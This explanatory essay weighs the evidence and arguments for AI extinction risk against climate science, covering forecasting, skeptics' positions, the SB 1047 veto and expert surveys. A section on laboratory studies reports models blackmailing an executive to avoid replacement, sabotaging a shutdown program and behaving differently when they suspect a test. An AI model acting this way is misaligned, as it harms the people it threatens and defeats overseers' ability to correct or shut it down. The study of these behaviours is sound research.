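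The two forecasters' answers differ only on the 1% of questions that concern very rare events. On those questions, under a common logarithmic scoring rule, the forecaster who exaggerates scores something like 0.01 worse on average. Averaged over all the questions, the difference is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. After N questions, chance variation in the average score is about √(0.1/N), which shrinks to 0.0001 only at ten million questions. It has to be well below that for a clear result, so Narayanan and Kapoor put the number of questions needed at around 100 million. With the Brier score, which squares the errors, the difference is about 0.000001 and the number needed rises to around a trillion.

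Their conclusion that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks is too strong. Their huge numbers depend on giving the two forecasters different questions, almost all about events that are not rare, so luck on those questions outweighs the difference between the forecasters. Someone who wanted to catch the exaggerator would ask only about rare events. Suppose the exaggerator gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

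A few hundred well-chosen questions would therefore expose her. They would not show that someone good at forecasting rare floods or coups is also good at forecasting extinction from AI, but this is the same problem of missing precedents. The calculation adds less than it seems to, and the argument depends on the absence of both precedent and theory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The scoring rules may also raise estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so a forecaster with only a rough range in mind has reason to choose a number towards the top of it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible reasons for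 underestimating the risk because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

### Deciding without the numbers

A government that ignores every p(doom) estimate still has to decide what to do, and its decision will reflect some view of how likely the danger is. Narayanan and Kapoor take such a view when they say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, but a vaguer one, and people understand such words very differently.

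Probability estimates can also mislead. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if the figure were about a thousand times lower.

Changes in the forecast of an unusual event can be useful. On Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24, though some commentators had insisted two weeks earlier that it wouldn't. Wars have many precedents, so this success doesn't show that forecasters can do the same for extinction. But two people who disagree about extinction can also estimate the chance of an earlier event, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that blacks out the American power grid for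 a day. If the attack happens, the one who thought it almost impossible has more reason to reconsider their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They favour forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the economy, because people can check these within a few years, but they warn that the event being forecast has to be meaningful. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined intelligence by graduate exam performance.

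Another reader, commenting under the essay, points out a difference from climate change. Climate modellers can work out what happens if nobody tries to cut emissions and compare that with the effect of a policy. AI has no such baseline, because companies already exert some control over AI when they make their products do what customers want. A government therefore can't tell from an estimate of 10% which precautions the forecaster took for granted. Forecasters could partly solve this problem by stating their assumptions, such as that no new laws pass.

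Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about how people use estimates of extinction risk. Cost-benefit analysis multiplies a harm by its probability. If extinction counts as infinitely bad because it prevents all future lives, any probability above zero outweighs everything else. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Even if the harm is finite, a 1% risk of killing eight billion people comes to 80 million expected deaths, which could justify halting AI development based on a guess.

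The mathematician Timothy Gowers, in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), reports an argument of this finite kind. Jacob Tsimerman, who gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety, thinks that everyone who can help should. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. Gowers had always worried more about climate change, but he agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be about AI. The multiplication is correct, even counting only people alive today. The 0.1 is doubtful because nobody can check whether a research programme has had that effect. But this doubt is a much weaker objection to a cheap institute than to a ban on large AI models. If Tsimerman's figure were a hundred times too high, the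 expected saving would still be 80,000 lives.

The remaining disagreement is about Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that a state owes a justification to the people whose freedom it restricts. People who would die in a catastrophe could demand a justification too, and could reasonably reject the answer that a company was allowed to endanger them because nobody could calculate the odds. The principle favours the skeptics only if restricting the technology requires a justification and building it doesn't.

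The 2024 argument is thus a dismissal of extinction risk as speculative. It uses a stronger version of the first premise, that the harm is too uncertain even to estimate, and the second premise, that restrictions are burdensome. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the burden would fall more heavily on some groups, such as people and companies that benefit from openly released models.

### From dismissal to waiting

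Narayanan and Kapoor came closer to an argument for waiting in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly however fast it improves. They also define a speculative risk more exactly, as one where we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out through further observation or research. For example, early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and within weeks further measurements had all but ruled that out. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category.

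This definition introduces the third premise, that better evidence will come, and slow adoption supports the fourth, that there will still be time to act on it. In the meantime, they want governments to make society more resilient by funding research on AI risks, requiring companies to report incidents, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. Several of these measures are meant to gather evidence. They therefore consider extinction too speculative to justify restrictions, but still worth investigating.

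The asteroid comparison is weak because astronomers knew in advance which measurements would settle the question, while it is much less clear what would settle it for AI. Slow adoption is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI company can give a new model access to its own computers the week it finishes training it, even if a hospital takes twenty years to reorganise itself around AI. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations would also do harm if they were wrong about the danger. They favour competition and openly released models, but acknowledge that both would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

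### Steven Pinker's case against the scenarios and the odds

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the scenarios as well as the numbers. In a comment published in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI extinction start with a couple of assumptions and then add one dubious assumption after another. The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the comment, said his own view was not far from Pinker's. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same complaint. The reviewer says the book's claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, but that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a string of thought experiments instead.

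An extinction scenario becomes less likely with each assumption it requires. Ten independent assumptions that each have an 80% chance of being true have about an 11% chance of all being true. That is close to Hubinger's figure, and hardly anyone would call an 11% chance of human extinction too small to bother with. To show that the risk is negligible, a critic has to show that particular assumptions are very unlikely or that the scenario requires a great many of them. Multiplying the chances may also understate the risk, because the assumptions may depend on one another and there may be several routes to the same disaster.

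*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) adds that there is no standard argument to answer and no single text that unites the AI safety community. They wrote the essay for Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Calling the worry unfalsifiable is a way of dismissing it as speculative, since a claim that no observation could count against would be a poor basis for policy. One reader objected that they were ruling out every kind of evidence except the empirical kind. A better answer is that the theory behind the worry makes testable predictions, for example that strongly goal-directed systems will resist attempts to switch them off. If careful tests of increasingly capable systems kept failing to find this resistance, the worry should weaken.

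Pinker accepted that AI has real dangers but called most extinction scenarios preposterous in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which he published in September after Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him to a public debate. He argued that people who believe these scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

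In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6, a recent OpenAI model, is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense. He expects later models to be better still, and sees no good argument that progress must stop just short of human ability. Abilities also tend to go together in AI systems, as they do in people and animals, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts. Alexander lists several of Pinker's earlier doubts about AI that later models disproved, and his argument is the stronger one on this point.

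His reply works less well against the point about experiments. Intelligence alone can't make living cells grow faster, so a machine that had to test something on them would be slowed down, and people might have time to notice what it was doing. The delay would not make the machine harmless, because a system could be far from all-knowing and still kill a great many people.

In November Pinker returned to the subject in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He begins with one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander helped write. In that ending, an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker then notes that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination. Pinker takes the Rubio odds from a prediction market,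 where traders lose money if they are wrong and everyone will learn the answer in 2028. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity dies out, so a market can't test Alexander's odds this way. But his odds cover every way AI might kill everyone, so making one detailed story look silly gives little reason to lower them.

Pinker explained his distrust of such odds in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes the passage. He wrote that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001 for a rare event in a complex system is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He applied this even to estimates that scientists extrapolate from the pattern of past events.

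If he is right, confident reassurance is as hard to justify as confident alarm, because someone who can't tell 1% from 0.001% can't rule out 1%. When Pinker attacks the odds, he is dismissing the risk as speculative, which relies on the first premise. When he calls the scenarios preposterous, he is denying the danger, and that denial depends on his argument about intelligence. Lee Raymond's 1997 speech on climate change similarly combined two claims. Pinker also says that talk of doom may be counterproductive, which is a version of the second premise, but he doesn't argue that waiting will bring better evidence.

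### Philip Ball and Jerry Kaplan

The science writer Philip Ball thinks that arguing about the probabilities concedes too much. In October 2026 he wrote *We're all going to die, but not from AI* about the alarm that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon, a researcher, had announced that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, then told the BBC that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter responded only with shock. Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where these claims came from. He thinks the industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of its own genius, and that most people assume the makers of the technology know best.

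Ball has a point about expertise. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) made it more exactly by separating what Coxon was in a position to know, such as what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, from what was speculative or outside his field. Someone who trains AI models need not know much about epidemics or how governments respond to emergencies. That is a good reason not to take Hubinger's 10% on trust, but it doesn't show that the true figure is near zero, because people with a bad reason for a belief can still be right. Alexander, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), adds that AI researchers outside the companies are just as worried. Ball's title denies the danger, but his argument about framing supports only a dismissal and hardly uses the four premises.

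Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first PhDs in artificial intelligence in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, rejects the extinction risk most bluntly of the group. In an interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he described a fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity, and called it "complete and absolute nonsense". He wants the public to focus on nearer and more obvious risks, such as cybersecurity and product liability.

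Kaplan may be right that machines will never become conscious and resent us, but the usual account of losing control doesn't require it. The agent that learned to go to a spot instead of a coin was not conscious of anything. Kaplan himself compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, and says that AI agents are different because they can act. Anyone who denies that agents could ever become dangerous enough to threaten everyone needs an argument about agents, because an argument against conscious machines doesn't rule out that danger.

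Many skeptics share his preference for nearer risks. Marcus accepts that AI is already causing harm, and thinks the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) reviewed the assumptions behind arguments for existential risk from AI and concluded that such speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI does now. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil want researchers to look less at the worst conceivable outcome and more at how AI is embedded in society.

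This is another form of the second premise, in which the thing given up is attention. The argument is strongest when a legislature has time for only one AI bill. It is weaker for measures that address both ordinary harms and extinction risk, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents, which would reveal those harms as well as early signs that people were losing control of AI.

### The veto of SB 1047

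In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state sue them if a model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage in certain kinds of disaster.

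Some opponents of the bill thought it addressed the wrong dangers. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, wrote to Wiener that it focused heavily on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination. She was mostly dismissing the existential risks as speculative. In the same year, a group of researchers that included Narayanan and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called for "science- and evidence-based" AI policy. They wanted more research into the risks AI adds beyond those of existing technology, and more disclosure by the companies. Their position is closer to an argument for waiting while taking steps to gather evidence.

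Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his message he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller, more specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He also feared that it would hold back useful innovation. He would not settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

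Newsom was arguing for waiting. He accepted that the harm might be real, said the measure was costly, expected better analysis to come, and assumed that acting later would still work. His complaint about smaller models is a separate, weak point, since the obvious remedy would be to cover some of them too. Wiener answered that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to suggest the bill lacked an empirical basis. Advocates of waiting should also be concerned that the veto blocked requirements for safety plans and audits, which would have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted.

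Unlike the Global Climate Coalition, Governor Newsom followed up on his call for more evidence. He appointed Li and other experts to study the question, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. On September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto, he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It leaves out the vetoed bill's audits and shutdown requirement, and neither the law nor the veto message specifies what finding would justify restoring them.

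## How does the evidence for AI extinction risk compare with the evidence for climate change?

Governor Newsom wanted an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading before he would regulate them. Climate scientists can now offer something similar for warming, because they have published projections since 1970 and enough years have passed to check them. AI researchers have no such record for extinction. How much this favours the AI skeptics depends partly on which climate evidence is used for the comparison. Climate scientists had much less evidence in 1980 than they have now, and even today there is little evidence about whether climate change could kill everyone.

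### Theory, measurements and past cases

The physics of warming starts with a laboratory measurement. In 1859 the physicist John Tyndall passed heat through tubes of gas and found that carbon dioxide absorbs some of it. A carbon dioxide molecule behaves the same way in a tube as it does ten kilometres up, so physicists could estimate how much heat a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap long before anyone detected warming. Most of the uncertainty lies in how clouds, water vapour and the ocean respond.

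In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim that goal-directed AI systems will tend to gather resources and resist being switched off. They considered idealised agents that always choose the best available action, and showed that in many environments such an agent would do better, under most possible goals, by keeping its options open than by being shut down. But developers train real models on particular tasks, so the models are far from perfect agents and their goals aren't drawn from the whole range of possible goals. Nobody has shown that trained models are similar enough to Turner's agents for the proof to apply to them. The proof makes the worry more credible but doesn't show how large the risk is.

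There is even less theory about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reported a warning from leading AI researchers that the world isn't ready for the "intelligence explosion" that might follow. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, thinks today's best AI systems make such a process plausible, but argues that we lack clear frameworks even for thinking about its likely outcomes. If he is right, that counts equally against confident forecasts of disaster and of a good outcome.

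Climate scientists also measure the quantities that appear in their theory. They have tracked carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958. In 1987, French and Soviet researchers published measurements of air trapped in Antarctic ice over 160,000 years, which showed that carbon dioxide and temperature had risen and fallen together. This correlation alone doesn't show which caused the other, but it would be hard to explain if the climate barely responded to carbon dioxide.

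AI researchers can measure capabilities, such as the length of the tasks that agents complete, but this is more like measuring carbon dioxide than measuring warming. They have no equivalent of climate sensitivity that would tell them how much a given increase in capability raises the chance that people lose control of AI.

Accident records can't supply that figure. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal uses terrorism to show how little even a good record helps with estimating extinction risk. Researchers catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the death tolls follow a regular curve, with larger attacks becoming steadily rarer. If the curve continued to the whole human population, the chance of terrorists killing everyone in the next 50 years would be about 3 in a billion. But the data cover only three orders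 of magnitude, and the extrapolation covers another seven. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer 1,000 times smaller, and new weapons could make it much larger. AI has killed far fewer people than terrorists have. Extrapolating from those deaths would give a tiny probability of extinction, but it would be misleading because the extinction scenarios involve systems that nobody has built yet.

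### Predictions that have come due

The best reason to think that climate scientists understand warming is that they predicted it. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, by Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, compares 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the warming that followed, up to 2017 or the end of the projection if that came sooner. For ten of them, the difference between projected and measured warming was small enough to be statistical noise. Of the rest, four projected too much warming and three too little.

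A climate projection can miss because the climate model is wrong or because the modellers misjudged future greenhouse gas emissions. Only the first is a failure of climate science. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much warming each model produced for each extra watt of trapped heat per square metre, then multiplied this by 3.7, the number of watts from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A model that warms by 0.5°C per watt, for example, gets a figure of 1.85°C. They calculated the same figure from observed temperatures and actual greenhouse gas levels, and 14 of the 17 projections agreed with it. The climatologist James Hansen's two higher scenarios from 1988 had shown too much warming over time, but they agreed with observations once the comparison allowed for actual emissions.

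Some of the early successes involved luck. Several models from the 1970s left out the ocean's delaying effect on warming, which made them respond too strongly. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors roughly cancelled. A short or noisy record also makes it easier for a projection to pass. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main test because ten years was too little time to learn much from it. The test also doesn't settle climate sensitivity, which RealClimate (2019), a site where climate scientists write for the public, still lists as a real uncertainty. But all 17 projections showed warming, and most got its pace about right.

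Researchers cannot check a forecast of extinction in this way, but they can check forecasts of AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, ran the tournament in which AI experts and professional forecasters disagreed widely about extinction. It also asked participants when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the forecasters' was 2035, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

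The institute's later panel of experts has had a similar surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance is the same each year. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the software that checked the proof, certified it. The early proof doesn't refute the 60% forecast. But most of the panel's forecasts also fell far short of AI company leaders' predictions, and this one now looks too slow.

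These misses weaken skeptical arguments that rely on slow progress, but they provide much less evidence about whether people will be able to control the resulting systems.

### Laboratory studies of misaligned behaviour

In one of the best-known experiments on that question, published in June 2025, Anthropic put 16 AI models from several companies in charge of email at a fictional firm. Each model could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own model, Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and leading models from OpenAI, Google and xAI also used blackmail in most of theirs. The researchers had not instructed any of the models to do so. In the same year, Palisade Research, a nonprofit, found that some OpenAI models sabotaged a program that was about to switch them off.

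The experiments bear on one of the conditions for losing control, that AI systems are inclined to act against people's wishes. They make it hard to argue that a model will never do so unless someone tells it to, but they are a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers had written the story so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid being replaced. Claude also resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that it thought the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was probably in a test. If that pattern is general, staged tests may understate the problem.

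In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared this kind of research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted to find humanlike abilities, relied heavily on striking anecdotes, and often lacked the control experiments needed to rule out simpler explanations. A model that writes a blackmail note may be continuing the kind of story it has been given. That makes little difference to the executive if the model can also send the note. But it matters a good deal for extinction risk, because to cause extinction an AI system would have to pursue a hostile plan for a long time in many different situations.

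To kill everyone, the system would also have to hide from its overseers and then defeat whatever governments did in response, and no laboratory can test that. Tyndall's measurements still hold because carbon dioxide has not changed since 1859. But the models in a 2025 experiment are not the ones people fear, and further training could remove the behaviour from later models or teach them to conceal it. In their 2026 review, Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a fair verdict on studies like these, even though OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its agents had also misbehaved outside staged tests.

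### What the experts think

Several teams have measured agreement among climate scientists. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, of whom 82% said that human activity was a significant cause of changing global temperatures. Among those who specialised in climate and published mostly about it, 75 of 77 said so. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on global warming or global climate change. About two-thirds stated no position on the cause, and 97% of the rest attributed warming to people. Critics objected to how many abstracts stated no position, but Cook's team had also asked scientists to rate their own full papers. Far fewer of those papers were rated neutral, and agreement among the rest was again 97%. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 3,000 newer climate papers and found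 four that were skeptical of human-caused warming.

All these figures concern the claim that people are warming the planet. Climate scientists disagree much more about how bad the warming will be and what to do about it.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, conducts the longest-running survey of AI researchers. It asks them for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents may therefore have in mind a future in which everyone survives but people have permanently lost control. According to Alexander, the latest round, from 2024, drew 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half gave a probability of at least 10%, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority.

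For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the three versions of the extinction question, of which each respondent saw one at random. One asked about future AI advances in general, another only about the next 100 years, and a third only about people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

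The median estimate for extinction through losing control of AI was higher than the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one of the ways the second could happen. Different people answered each version of the question, and most of them probably picked a round number that felt about right. The mean for the general question was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

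AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15%, close to the 14% for Cook's survey of climate authors. Low response rates can bias results if worried people are keener to reply. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. People who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject gave an average answer of about 50% to a similar question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against this bias. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents were paid. The *FAQ* also reports that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

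AI Impacts found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so researchers already preoccupied with AI risk can't have produced the headline figure. But this result also makes the figure less useful as expert judgement, since researchers who had at most chatted about the subject a few times gave the same median answer as everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that only 21% of the AI experts it surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument behind Turner's proof. Still, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

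Other surveys reach different conclusions. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and Karanam answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not". AI Impacts objects that only 4% of the people invited took part and that the team seems to have discarded a fifth of the completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral critic, since it runs a rival survey, which has also been criticized. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how that survey's questions were framed and linked it to effective altruism, a charitable movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence.

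The Forecasting Research Institute compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well at predicting short-term events, mostly in politics and economics. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. These are the median answers that titotal quotes:

| Who answered | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | Human extinction by 2100, from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on the subject | 6% | 3% |
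| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates, asked for a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, given examples of rare events and asked for odds | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The experts' estimate for AI is about eight times that of the superforecasters. The experts know the technology better, but people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. The superforecasters are better at judging probabilities, though they earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and their forecast about the mathematics medal was less accurate than the experts'. A later project at the institute brought together 11 worried participants and 11 skeptical ones for eight weeks of reading and discussion, to try to find out what they disagreed about. At the end, the median worried participant still put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median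 skeptic put it at 0.12%.

The last two rows of the table are more troubling than the gap between experts and superforecasters. The graduates' estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000 when the institute changed how it asked the question. Examples such as being killed by lightning may have pulled the answers down, but asking for a percentage may equally pull them up, because people rarely think of percentages below one. Titotal gives the example of a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and offers what he thinks is a modest estimate, a 5% chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. AI researchers who answer 5% may be doing the same. Estimates can also be too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying together even odds for each of six stages,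 as though surviving one stage would not make Trump more likely to survive the next.

Even the most eminent AI researchers disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI. Alexander notes that Hinton has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50% and that Bengio campaigns about the danger, while LeCun, who runs an AI company, says he isn't worried. There may be more agreement about what to do. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But that is a much smaller share than 75 out of 77, and people can want to slow down for many reasons.

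### AI today and climate science from 1979 to 1990

Most of this climate evidence did not exist when governments first had to think about warming. When Jule Charney's group met in 1979, nobody had tested a projection against later temperatures, and the ice-core record came eight years later. Some of the projections then in print were wrong. Stephen Schneider had co-written a 1971 paper whose model responded far too weakly to carbon dioxide, and it is one of the three that failed Hausfather's second test. In 1990 the IPCC still couldn't tell whether the warming to date was natural.

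AI researchers today still have weaker evidence than Charney's group had. The top of Charney's range for climate sensitivity was three times the bottom. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, a factor of nearly 400,000. A temperature and a probability aren't strictly comparable, but warming of 1.5°C per doubling of CO2 would still change the climate noticeably, while a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is hardly a problem. A well-informed skeptic in 1979 could doubt the size and timing of the warming, but a well-informed skeptic about AI can still doubt that there is anything to worry about.

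AI researchers can test each new model as soon as it exists, and they have already seen some of the behaviour the theory predicted. In this respect they are better off than Charney's group, which couldn't experiment on the atmosphere of 2050 and had to rely on calculation.

Nobody can tell whether fears about AI will prove correct just from knowing that the field is young and its experts are anxious. The climate scientists of 1979 turned out to be right, and people who worry about AI sometimes see this as support for their own view, but people remember those scientists because they were right. In 1975, leading biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restrict experiments that combined genes from different species, because they feared creating dangerous organisms. The danger didn't appear, and within a few years the authorities had relaxed most of the rules.

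### Extinction compared with extinction

Comparing the evidence that AI will kill everyone with the evidence that people are warming the planet is also misleading, because the AI claim is about the worst possible result and the climate claim is about a cause. The matching climate claim is that warming could lead to human extinction. Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in 2022 that researchers had dangerously neglected this possibility.

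People die if the air is so hot and humid that their skin can't lose heat. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that such conditions would begin to occur in some places with about 7°C of global warming, and would spread to the places where most people now live with 11 or 12°C. Even at the top of Charney's range, 12°C would take more than two and a half doublings of carbon dioxide. People in cooler regions could survive the heat itself. To kill everyone, warming would probably have to set off famines, wars and the collapse of governments, and nobody has a tested model of that chain of events.

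The evidence for climate-caused extinction is thin in much the same way as the evidence for AI extinction. It rests on a theory of how things could go wrong, with a long series of social and political steps that people can only guess at. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) in the next century at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates, and anyone who agrees with them should reject both figures.

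Climate policy depends very little on whether warming could cause extinction. A government can doubt that warming will kill everyone and still tax carbon because of heatwaves, floods and failed harvests. AI also poses dangers short of extinction. In June 2026 MIT Sloan (2026) announced a study in which 272 experts from 37 countries judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, though a single bad hurricane can cost $100 billion. Harms on that scale could justify a good deal of regulation. But some proposals, such as a worldwide halt to building more capable systems, depend much more on the risk of extinction, for which the evidence is weakest.

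### Are AI skeptics on firmer ground than climate skeptics were?

AI skeptics have a good argument that their doubt is more reasonable than climate skeptics' doubt, because belief should be proportional to the evidence. Someone who doubted human-caused warming in 2001 had to explain away the measurements, the physics and the judgement of nearly all the specialists, and today's doubters must also explain why decades of projections were about right. The evidence for AI extinction risk consists of an untested theory, some contrived experiments and guesses that change with the wording of the question. The skeptics can add that AI researchers have a long history of promising too much. Japan put $850 million into its "Fifth Generation" computer project in the 1980s and ended it in 1992 with little to show for it. This history is a weaker argument now that AI has begun to beat forecasts.

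The usual reply is that weak evidence of danger is not evidence of safety, but a lack of evidence is reassuring if a real danger would probably have produced some by now. Suppose someone initially sees a 5% chance that AI will eventually kill everyone. If a real danger had a 90% chance of producing clear proof by now, the absence of proof should cut that 5% to about 0.5%. If it had only a 10% chance, the 5% should fall only to about 4.5%. In 1979 the ocean was delaying the warming, so the lack of a clear signal in the temperature record was poor evidence that carbon dioxide was harmless. Current AI systems can't defeat human resistance, so they would not have killed everyone by now even if their successors will. Our survival so far is therefore about equally poor evidence that AI is safe.

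AI Impacts defends its survey with a more modest version of this reply. It accepts that the researchers' answers are rough guesses, and thinks they call for urgent study of the problem more than for action based on the exact numbers. But many people used to assume that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax, and the survey showed that some researchers were worried.

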